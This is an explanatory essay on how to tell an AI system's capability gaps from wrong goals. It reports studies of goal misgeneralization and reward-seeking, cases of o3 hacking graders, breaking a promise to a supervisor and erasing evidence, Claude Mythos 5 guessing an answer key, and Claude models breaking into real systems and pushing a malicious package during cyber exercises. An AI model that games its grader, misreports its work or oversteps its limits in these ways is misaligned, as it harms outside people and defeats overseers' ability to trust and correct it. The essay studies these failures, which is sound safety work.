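From 2015 to 2025, people solved about three famous open problems a year, none of them with stated help from AI. In 2026 the number rose to 13, and AI was involved in every one. Pagel compiled these figures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, with help from Claude. They are strong evidence of how well AI systems can solve problems, but they don't measure how well the systems judge which problems are worth solving. People had already made that judgement for all 13, because a problem has to be famous before it can get onto such a list.

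Testing whether a system can pick interesting problems requires letting it choose them. The closest example among the year's well-known results was accidental. In August, before the successful proof, Jarred Sumner asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a different result, which Anthropic describes as an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude volunteered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The paper lists Claude as the author. According to the paper, Sumner guided the investigation, and two mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, studied the result and set it in context.

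Claude noticed that a result nobody had asked for might be worth reading, which took a small part of the judgement that the other cases never tested. But this is one result, in an area that Sumner chose. Nobody has published a list of the by-products that Claude passed over, or of the dull ones it may have offered to write up.

The proofs provide even less evidence about harmful goals. A system with secret harmful goals would still have good reason to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, because a correct proof earns approval and trust. The checks on the Lean code rule out some kinds of cheating. A system whose only goal was to get its code accepted could have proved a weaker statement under the right name, slipped in an unproved assumption or exploited a bug in the kernel. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had drawn up four questions for testing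 any such proof, which cover all of these tricks. Alpöge's code passed. That is good evidence about the code, but it reveals little about the system's goals, because a valid proof is the surest way to satisfy a careful checker whatever those goals are.

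## How can a capable system end up pursuing the wrong goal?

An AI system can learn a wrong goal without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. If the system has learned a wrong one, its developers may not find out until conditions change. Researchers first demonstrated this in the early 2020s with agents that played simple video games. Those agents were far smaller than today's language models, but the games make it easy to see what went wrong.

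### A coin, a wall and too many keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used a game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent typically trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a route, and it learned to play well.

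The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and it was apparently easier to learn.

The reward was correct, since the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, which produces a high score. The CoinRun agent scored badly on the same reward used to train it.

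"Go right" is only a guess about what the agent had learned, because it might have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which fits "go right" better. But the agent also had a critic, which estimated future reward and so guided the training of the part that chose the moves. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to them.

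More varied training largely solved the problem. When 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, because running right no longer always earned the reward. But someone has to notice that the coin is always by the wall before applying this fix, and few real tasks are as easy to inspect as CoinRun.

Sometimes training doesn't even determine which goal is the wrong one. Another of the agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the intended goal was to find lines rather than yellow things, and its training fit both goals equally well.

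An AI mathematician could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it trains only on problems that people chose because they found them interesting. The goals "prove things" and "prove things worth reading" then earn the same reward, because every training problem is already interesting, just as the coin was always at the wall. If somebody later asks the system to choose its own problems, it might return flawless proofs for ten thousand uninteresting puzzles about digits.

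The agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need came from the same set of experiments. It had learned to pursue keys, which were useful only for opening chests. It was trained on levels with twice as many locked chests as keys, then tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In a level with four chests and eight keys, it needed only four keys but went out of its way to collect all eight before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

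These experiments showed that a system trained with a correct reward can still fail to learn the goal behind it. They aren't evidence of harmful goals, since the worst either agent did was play badly. But Langosco and colleagues point out that a system that becomes incompetent in new conditions can only cause accidents, while one that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

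### Could the system have done what people wanted?

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization as acting in a goal-directed way in new conditions while earning little reward. This definition can also include an agent that lacks an ability. For example, the CoinRun agent may run to the end of the level because it can't recognise a coin anywhere else, in which case its goal doesn't seem to be at fault.

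Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the requirement that the system have the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal instead of the intended one. If the system couldn't have achieved the intended goal, they call the failure a capability failure.

They count a system as capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch. This might mean rewording its instructions or training it on a few more examples. The finished CoinRun agent could be tested by giving it a little extra practice with coins in the middle of the level. If it soon starts to collect them, it had the ability all along and was pursuing the wrong goal, but if it needs almost as much practice as a new agent, it lacked the ability. The result with 2% of levels suggests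 that the ability is easy to acquire, but those levels were included from the start of training, so the result doesn't settle what a finished agent could do.

Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in the right order, which changed from game to game. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is capability misgeneralization. When they left its view alone but replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and kept losing points, even though it could see the losses. It did worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have finished with 0 or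 1.

A language model can fail in a similar way without any reinforcement learning. The same researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of working out expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 by first asking the user for each unknown value. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" and, once the user told it, correctly answered 8. Gopher could evidently add 6 and 2, and its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values, but it behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one question first.

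The definition requires only that a system behaves *as if* it has a goal. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally, let alone want to pursue it. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it gives an odd result for the well-meaning system that offers number theorists a digit puzzle. Suppose the surprising facts in its training also happened to be interesting, so it learned to look for surprise. If the list of fifty much-loved theorems would quickly correct it, the system counts as capable of finding what number theorists like, and its mistake counts as goal misgeneralization, even though Christiano would call the same system aligned.

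The condition is good at ruling out systems that could not have done better, such as the one that saw its world upside down. It is less useful for separating a system that misunderstands people from one that doesn't care about them, because a little tuning might change the behaviour of either.

### Why better predictions can make things worse

Making a system more capable may do harm if it has the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues explain this with a planner that has two learned parts. One predicts the outcome of each plan, and the other, a reward model, scores the predicted outcomes. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score. Better predictions should make the planner less likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but if the reward model is systematically biased, they also make the planner better at achieving the wrong goal.

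Suppose such a planner is choosing what to prove for a group of number theorists, and it has two plans.

| | Interest to number theorists | Score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X: a theorem about primes | 8 | 3 |
| Plan Y: a digit puzzle | 2 | 9 |

The planner is trying to maximize the score, so by its own standard Y is the correct choice. At first its predictions are poor and it picks correctly only 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases it picks X by mistake, and the average interest of what it proves is

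0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4

Now improve its predictions until it picks correctly 95% of the time. The average interest falls to

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.3

The number theorists were better off when the planner made more mistakes. But its average score has since risen from 6.6 to 8.7, so a developer who looked only at the score would think the work had improved.

If the reward model had scored plans by how interesting they are, the planner's goal would have been to pick X. The same improvement in prediction would have raised average interest from 5.6 to 7.7.

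Better predictions can help even when the reward model is imperfect. Suppose the planner faces many choices like this one, and the reward model scores the duller plan higher in a tenth of them. Average interest then rises from 5.48 to 7.16 as the planner's predictions improve. With these numbers, the reward model would have to get more than half of the choices wrong before better predictions lowered the average. But better predictions still make results worse in the tenth that the reward model gets wrong, which is easy to miss because the average rises.

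A system's internal scoring can be wrong even if its developers rewarded the right thing. The CoinRun critic learned from a correct reward but still assigned a higher value to the wall than to the coin. As its predictions improved, a planner that relied on this critic would reach the wall more reliably.

The argument is clearest for systems with a separate part that scores outcomes. In a language model, knowledge and goals, if it has any, are spread through one large network, so developers can't be sure that improving one will leave the other unchanged. Ngo and colleagues use the planner to build intuition about such networks, not to describe how they work.

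### Learning to please the grader

Reward hacking starts with a flaw in the reward and may produce only a narrow trick. For example, a model that writes code might learn to add an instruction to skip any difficult test. It could do this without any internal representation of a grader.

Penalising misbehaviour may not be enough to stop it, because a developer who penalises only what they catch also rewards misbehaviour that escapes detection. Ngo and colleagues cite a precursor from 2001, in which digital organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards.

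A model could also learn something much more general, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavior reward-seeking and gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training. A user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly disregarded the user's request.

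A reward-seeking model is usually hard to tell from a helpful one, because graders mostly reward helpful behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If a model's style follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is probably trying to please the grader.

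The researchers first tried documents that described one preference at a time, but the results were ambiguous, so the documents had to describe two conflicting preferences. In one trial, they took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style for that reason. A helpful model might similarly assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

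The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 from a single training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set users against the leadership, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

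Højmark and colleagues then tried the method on honesty. Their test requires a model to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then gives it a task it can complete only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke it.

| What the documents implied | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
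| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. Coming to believe that the grader rewarded honesty led it to keep its word most of the time, although the documents also implied that the leadership would rather it didn't. It might well have passed a developer's honesty test if it had recognised the test as one.

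A lack of understanding doesn't explain this well. In one attempt, the late version recalled that the leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, considered how its work was usually graded, and broke the promise anyway. It had information about what people wanted but pursued a different aim. However, the researchers chose their examples by hand, and in an example about quotation marks, the model recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's. Some of its tendency to follow the grader's preferences could therefore come from what it happened to recall.

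Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit the tests for their code instead of passing them. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models, especially the first, had probably learned something broader than how to edit test files.

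These results don't establish how the released version of o3 behaves, since the versions in the study had no safety training and most of the tasks were short and simple. They also come from one training run. In December, vigji (2026) reported an attempt to repeat the study in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear, perhaps because training didn't make Olmo 3 a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their documents to work reliably, and they warned that a negative result on a new model could just mean the documents needed more adjustment.

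### Why more varied training may not fix it

An obvious remedy for the failure in CoinRun is to vary the training until pursuing the wrong goal no longer earns reward. But the forum post *Physics of RL* used a simple mathematical model to propose that variety might instead strengthen reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers a common way to compare and test them.

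As an invented example, suppose a model uses each strategy in proportion to its "weight", and each round of training multiplies the weight of any strategy that suits that round's task by 1.01. At first, a simple habit has 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking, and both earn full marks. If all 1,000 rounds use the same kind of task, both weights grow by the same factor, so the habit still has 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking at the end.

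If the 1,000 rounds are divided equally among ten kinds of task, each of which needs a different habit, then each habit suits only 100 rounds and its weight grows by a factor of 2.7. Reward-seeking suits all 1,000 rounds, so its weight grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends up nearly eight times that of any habit. In *Physics of RL*, too, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely to begin with.

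But finding out what the user wants and doing it would also work on all ten kinds of task, so its weight would grow just as fast. Training on varied tasks favours general strategies over narrow ones, whether or not they are good. Which general strategy becomes dominant depends on how likely each was at the start and how often the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. In those cases, reward-seeking gets a reward that helpfulness doesn't.

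The CoinRun remedy worked because, once the coin was moved, running right no longer always earned the reward. No change of task can separate reward-seeking from the reward in this way, because the reward is by definition whatever the grader gives. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well, so training has nothing to penalise. Varied tasks might still help if they made the grader's preferences harder to predict than the user's, but developers can't count on that.

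So far the case for this effect of variety is mainly theoretical. Apollo Research reports testing the framework on several models and training methods, which is a reason to trust its account of how traits spread. But that doesn't establish whether variety has made any leading model seek reward. The o3 study can't establish this either, because it compared earlier and later versions from one training run, not training with more and less variety.

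### Is a reward-seeker dangerous?

Using single quotation marks to please a grader is harmless, but reward-seeking is more dangerous when the grading is poor or absent. A reward-seeker with a poor grader will prefer work that looks correct to work that is correct, and without a grader nothing keeps its behaviour in line with what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues also raise the possibility that, in the extreme case, such a model would try to take control of the process that assigns its reward.

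A model might seek reward as an end in itself, or only to protect some other goal, for example because a low score would lead its developers to retrain it. A model with the second motive would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it. The o3 study can't distinguish these motives, because both lead a model to do what it thinks the grader rewards. The 87% figure is therefore good evidence that the model had a wrong goal in that test, but not that it was hiding a harmful one.

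There is some evidence that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training models to hack their rewards made them more misaligned in situations unlike those they had trained on. Prompts that made the hack part of the requested task reduced this effect but didn't reliably remove it. So the damage may come partly from teaching a model that it can earn reward by doing what its developers don't want, rather than entirely from the hack itself.

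A trait can even spread without earning any reward of its own, if it tends to accompany something that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows such traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. Leaving out any changes that occur as a trait is passed on, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z̄ is the average level of the trait, Δz̄ is the change in that average, w is each individual's success, w̄ is average success, and Cov(w, z) measures how much the trait and success vary together. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs and earns reward for the 50 that are correct. The word "clearly" appears in 30 of the correct proofs and 10 of the incorrect ones. The covariance is 0.1 and average success is 0.5, so the change is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the model learns to write like its correct proofs, the share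 containing "clearly" rises from 40% to 60%, though nobody rewarded the word. A harmful goal could spread in the same way, but only if it correlated with success in that training run, which the equation can't predict.

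## How can one tell a lack of understanding from a wrong goal?

The well-meaning system and the score-chasing system both give number theorists the digit puzzle, so to tell which one they have, researchers must question the system, or change something and watch what it does next. They have four main ways to do this, and each can mislead them.

The simplest test is to ask the system what number theorists want to read, then compare its answer with what it gives them. If it describes deep theorems about primes but keeps sending digit puzzles, it doesn't lack that knowledge. But a language model may give the right description when asked and still fail to use it while working, much as a person can know that a colleague is vegetarian and still order them a ham sandwich. The wording of the question can also change the answer, and a system with something to gain might lie.

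Researchers can also give the system information it may lack, such as the list of fifty much-loved theorems, and see whether its behavior changes. If it doesn't, a wrong goal becomes more likely, though the system may have learned too little from the list. A change suggests that the system lacked understanding, but a score-chasing system might also change its behavior if it took the list as a hint about what its grader would reward.

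Shah, Varma and colleagues proposed brief training as a test for goal misgeneralization. It can show that the system was already able to choose good theorems, but not why it didn't choose them. Training can also change both a system's goals and its abilities.

Finally, researchers can repeat a task many times and check whether the errors are random or consistently favor one kind of answer. A system that always picks the theorem with the shorter proof may be pursuing a different goal, while one that picks at random probably isn't. But a misunderstanding can also cause consistent errors. If the well-meaning system thinks "interesting" means "surprising", it will choose the more surprising theorem every time.

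A system might also hide an ability, which could make a wrong goal look like ignorance in any of these tests.

### A hundred pairs of theorems

Suppose researchers collect 100 pairs of theorems and ask a group of number theorists which theorem in each pair they would rather read. The researchers ask two AI systems to predict the group's choices. In a separate session, they ask each system to pick one theorem from every pair to send to the group.

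| | Predicts the group's choice | Picks the group's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 55 | 55 |
| System B | 85 | 55 |

Anyone who saw only the picks would think the systems were equally bad. Flipping a coin would do as well or better nearly one time in five.

System A predicts about as badly as it picks, so it shows no sign of knowing more than its picks suggest. It has a capability gap, and more examples of the group's taste might help. It may also have a wrong goal, but these figures can't reveal one, because a system that doesn't know what people want would do badly whatever its goal.

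System B made 45 bad picks but predicted the group's choice wrongly in only 15 pairs, so it had predicted correctly in at least 30 of the pairs where it picked badly. Most of its bad picks therefore don't come from ignorance of the group's taste. The researchers need to compare answers pair by pair, because equal totals can come from different pairs. System A's 55 correct predictions and 55 good picks, for example, could have as few as ten pairs in common.

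We would expect the gap of 30 if B had a wrong goal, but there are also innocent explanations. If the researchers asked for "the better theorem", B may have chosen the more important one, or the one more useful to students. It may have had less time to think when picking than when predicting. If it also had to write a proof, it may have sent the only one of the two theorems it could prove, which would be a different capability gap.

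The researchers could rule most of these out by repeating the session with both proofs supplied, the same time to think, and the instruction "Send the theorem that this group would rather read." If B now picks the favourite 85 times, the old instruction caused the earlier mistakes. If B still picks it only 55 times, they could look at what the bad picks have in common. Suppose nearly all of them have the shorter proof, and B's scoring program rewards it for the number of theorems it gets through. The researchers could then change the program to reward long proofs and tell B about the change. If B only had a habit of choosing short proofs, it would probably keep choosing them, but a system trying to raise its score would switch to long ones.

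### Models that admit to cheating

Some real models resemble system B. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, set them programming and AI research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned that, and disabled part of the timing, so it seemed almost infinitely fast.

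After one such plan to cheat, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. All ten answers were "no." So o3 could tell that it wasn't doing what people wanted, unlike the simulated claw that fooled its supervisors. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended, so a misunderstanding is possible there.

METR also tried telling o3 what was wanted, by adding different instructions to the prompt for one task and running each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 runs.

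Unclear instructions don't explain these results well. METR suggests that models may treat such tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, and concedes that o3 could probably tell that the scientists were invented. The cheating depended heavily on the task. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where it could see the entire scoring function, which may have given it the idea. People who did METR's tasks also had a financial reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People do have easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late.

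Some cases involve both ignorance and a wrong aim. In a programming contest, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere within reach and wrote code to read them, but there were none to read. METR counted this as reward hacking. It left out another task, in which models used forbidden operations, because it couldn't tell whether they did so for the score or had forgotten the rule.

More recent models have behaved similarly. METR later studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two of the cases. An Anthropic agent used a loophole even though its instructions prohibited cheating and workarounds. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence. The second case is especially hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because an agent that thought it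 had complied would have had no reason to erase anything. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Anthropic found an even closer match for system B when it reviewed the training of its model Claude Mythos 5. In one episode, the model concluded that the correct answer to a question was 7 but answered 6, because it thought the answer key probably had 6. Anthropic used an AI classifier to look for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned that it could ignore it and then broke it. The classifier flagged 2.0% of episodes late in Mythos 5's training. Guessing at the answer key made up 15.5% of all flagged episodes. The largest category, deciding that the tests wouldn't check the constraint, made up 42.1%.

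### Do the errors scatter or lean?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is consistent. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from their own average. Suppose the correct rating for a theorem's interest is 70 out of 100. A model that always answers 50 has a bias of 20, so its mean squared error is 400, all of it from bias. A model that answers 50 half the time and 90 the other half is right on average, so its error, also 400, comes entirely from variance. A third model, which answers 40 half the time and 80 the other half, averages 60, so it has a squared bias of 100, a variance of 400 and a total error of 500. Hägele and colleagues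 call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 80% for this model.

The researchers adapted this formula to their tasks. On multiple-choice questions they applied it to the probability a model gave each option, and on programming tasks to the list of tests its code passed. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

On every task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered. This comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the scatter, since a long argument may just make more wrong answers look plausible.

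Larger Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion parameters) made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were, if anything, less consistent, but this trend was noisy.

In tests with o4-mini, averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and did not change bias, as the formula predicts. If the third model in the example averaged four answers at a time, its variance would fall from 400 to 100, but its squared bias would still be 100. Averaging is therefore a good way to reveal bias, at least for questions that a model can answer repeatedly, but it is much harder to do with actions that can't be undone.

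Hägele and colleagues treated bias as the sign of misalignment and variance as the sign of a "hot mess". They concluded that advanced AI was more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In a blog post about the work, they made the stronger claim that incoherence, rather than "systematic misalignment", increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder.

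The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that a lack of ability can also cause bias. In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The smaller models strayed from the path and got stuck, which biased their errors, but nobody would conclude from this that they had a different goal.

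The post also pointed out that error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. According to the post, a very capable model could have a tiny error that was nearly all variance, and this would not be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would still be "a much better position to be in", because any goal the model hadn't been trained to pursue would be unlikely to stay the same from one attempt to the next.

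The objection about ability matters most here, because bias can come from a wrong goal, a missing skill or a false belief, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear correct answers, for which they believed developers had trained the models towards the right objective. They worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve if the training objective itself is wrong. A system rewarded for every correct theorem, interesting or not, has a wrong objective of this kind.

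Still, the method would help with system B, whose 55 good picks out of 100 look close to chance. If the researchers repeated every choice 30 times and B's picks kept changing, it would probably be failing to use information it has, for whatever reason. If it sent the same unwanted theorem nearly every time, they would have better grounds to suspect a goal.

### When Claude attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that applied tests like these to four incidents in which Claude models had done real damage. The models had broken into other people's computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of data, called a flag, in a simulated network. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

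In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, after looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and registering with a disposable email address. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all probably security companies' scanners. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated.

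In its first account, in July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. By then, its researchers had rerun the models many times from points partway through the incidents, changing what the models saw.

They first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. This looks like a larger version of system B's gap between prediction and choice, but the copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the testers' assurance that there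 was no internet access. That assurance gave the model in the exercise an honest reason to doubt the evidence, at least at first.

Mythos 5 answered less consistently when questioned partway through. Soon after it committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% over the next 180 actions or so, even as signs that the internet was real accumulated. The model was also twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted possible harm and was asked why it was continuing, it usually went back to saying that everything was simulated. It stopped or cut back its plans in only 7% of these cases.

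Researchers gave Mythos 5 better evidence that its target was real, such as genuine security certificates, just as it was about to commit to the plan. The share of reruns in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without this evidence. When they then added a line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by that route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

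Neither simple explanation fits this behavior well. If Mythos 5 had cared only about the flag, the blunt statement shouldn't have stopped it. If it had made an honest mistake while trying not to hurt anyone, strong evidence should have made it more careful. It behaved as if outsiders mattered only once it was certain they existed. That is a fault in its goals, although its belief was also wrong. Anthropic calls the two parts of the problem "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

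The model also seemed to lose track of limits as it worked. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time three turns later. The drop might come from poor attention to an old instruction, which would be a capability gap, or from a weak commitment to following it.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company it had found as real, but the name was nearly the same as that of the fictional company in the exercise, and the model assumed it had permission to attack. The researchers reran this incident with four versions of the evidence.

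| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Information about permission made a large difference, so a false belief about having permission explains much more of this incident than of Mythos 5's. But Opus 4.7 was careless about that belief. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, yet every time the researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted that nobody had.

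An unreleased research model, the third that Anthropic studied closely, tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In the original run it stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. However, when the researchers gave it a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command didn't work. So at least some of the recklessness occurred because the models could see no acceptable way to stop.

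The errors in the two cases where models mistook the internet for a simulation were also biased in one direction. When the research model repeated its investigation, it concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated, which allowed it to continue. The bias could also be innocent, because Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments, and a model in doubt may have learned to guess "simulation".

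The effect of further training is some evidence that ignorance wasn't the whole problem. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that had more training in appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks that earned reward only if the model accepted failure. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the final model averaged about 4.1 and the version with extra training about 2.8. Practice at giving up would not obviously make a model better at recognising the real internet. It seems more likely that a model under less pressure to finish is less inclined to explain the evidence away. The comparison used 12 artificial scenarios and an AI grader, so the exact scores don't mean much.

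Anthropic also used tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, the tools showed an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive because the tools can make things up, though it would be strong evidence of insincerity if they were reliable.

### Models that know they are in a test

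When Anthropic built simulated versions of these exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. A simulation can't easily distinguish a model that is reckless about real people from one that has correctly concluded that no real people can be hurt.

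Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had unintentionally avoided that problem. Its testers deliberately gave models access to the open internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, and in July 2026 they discovered that some agents had been targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise. In the most serious, it created an account on the software-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, leaves uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

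Newer models behaved better in this evaluation too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. If the models noticed the test, their good behaviour is poor evidence of how they would treat a real developer when they thought nobody was checking.

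Outsiders can run few of these tests, because most involve rerunning a model from the middle of an incident. In July, METR published a list of questions that an independent investigation should answer. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access of this kind to investigate the four incidents, and has published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis.

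## Does solving one problem solve the other?

Telling a capability gap from a wrong goal would matter less if fixing one also fixed the other. A system that fully understood people might never do anything terrible to them, and one with good goals might learn whatever it still needed to know. But one problem might also cause the other. In mathematics, a system that fails to recognise interesting work might end up with the wrong goal.

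### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Before language models, a common reply to warnings about AI was that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what people meant. One critic, Richard Loosemore, argued that an AI that couldn't tell making people happy from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would misunderstand too much else to become powerful. MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care," that an AI could understand what people meant and still not be motivated to do it.

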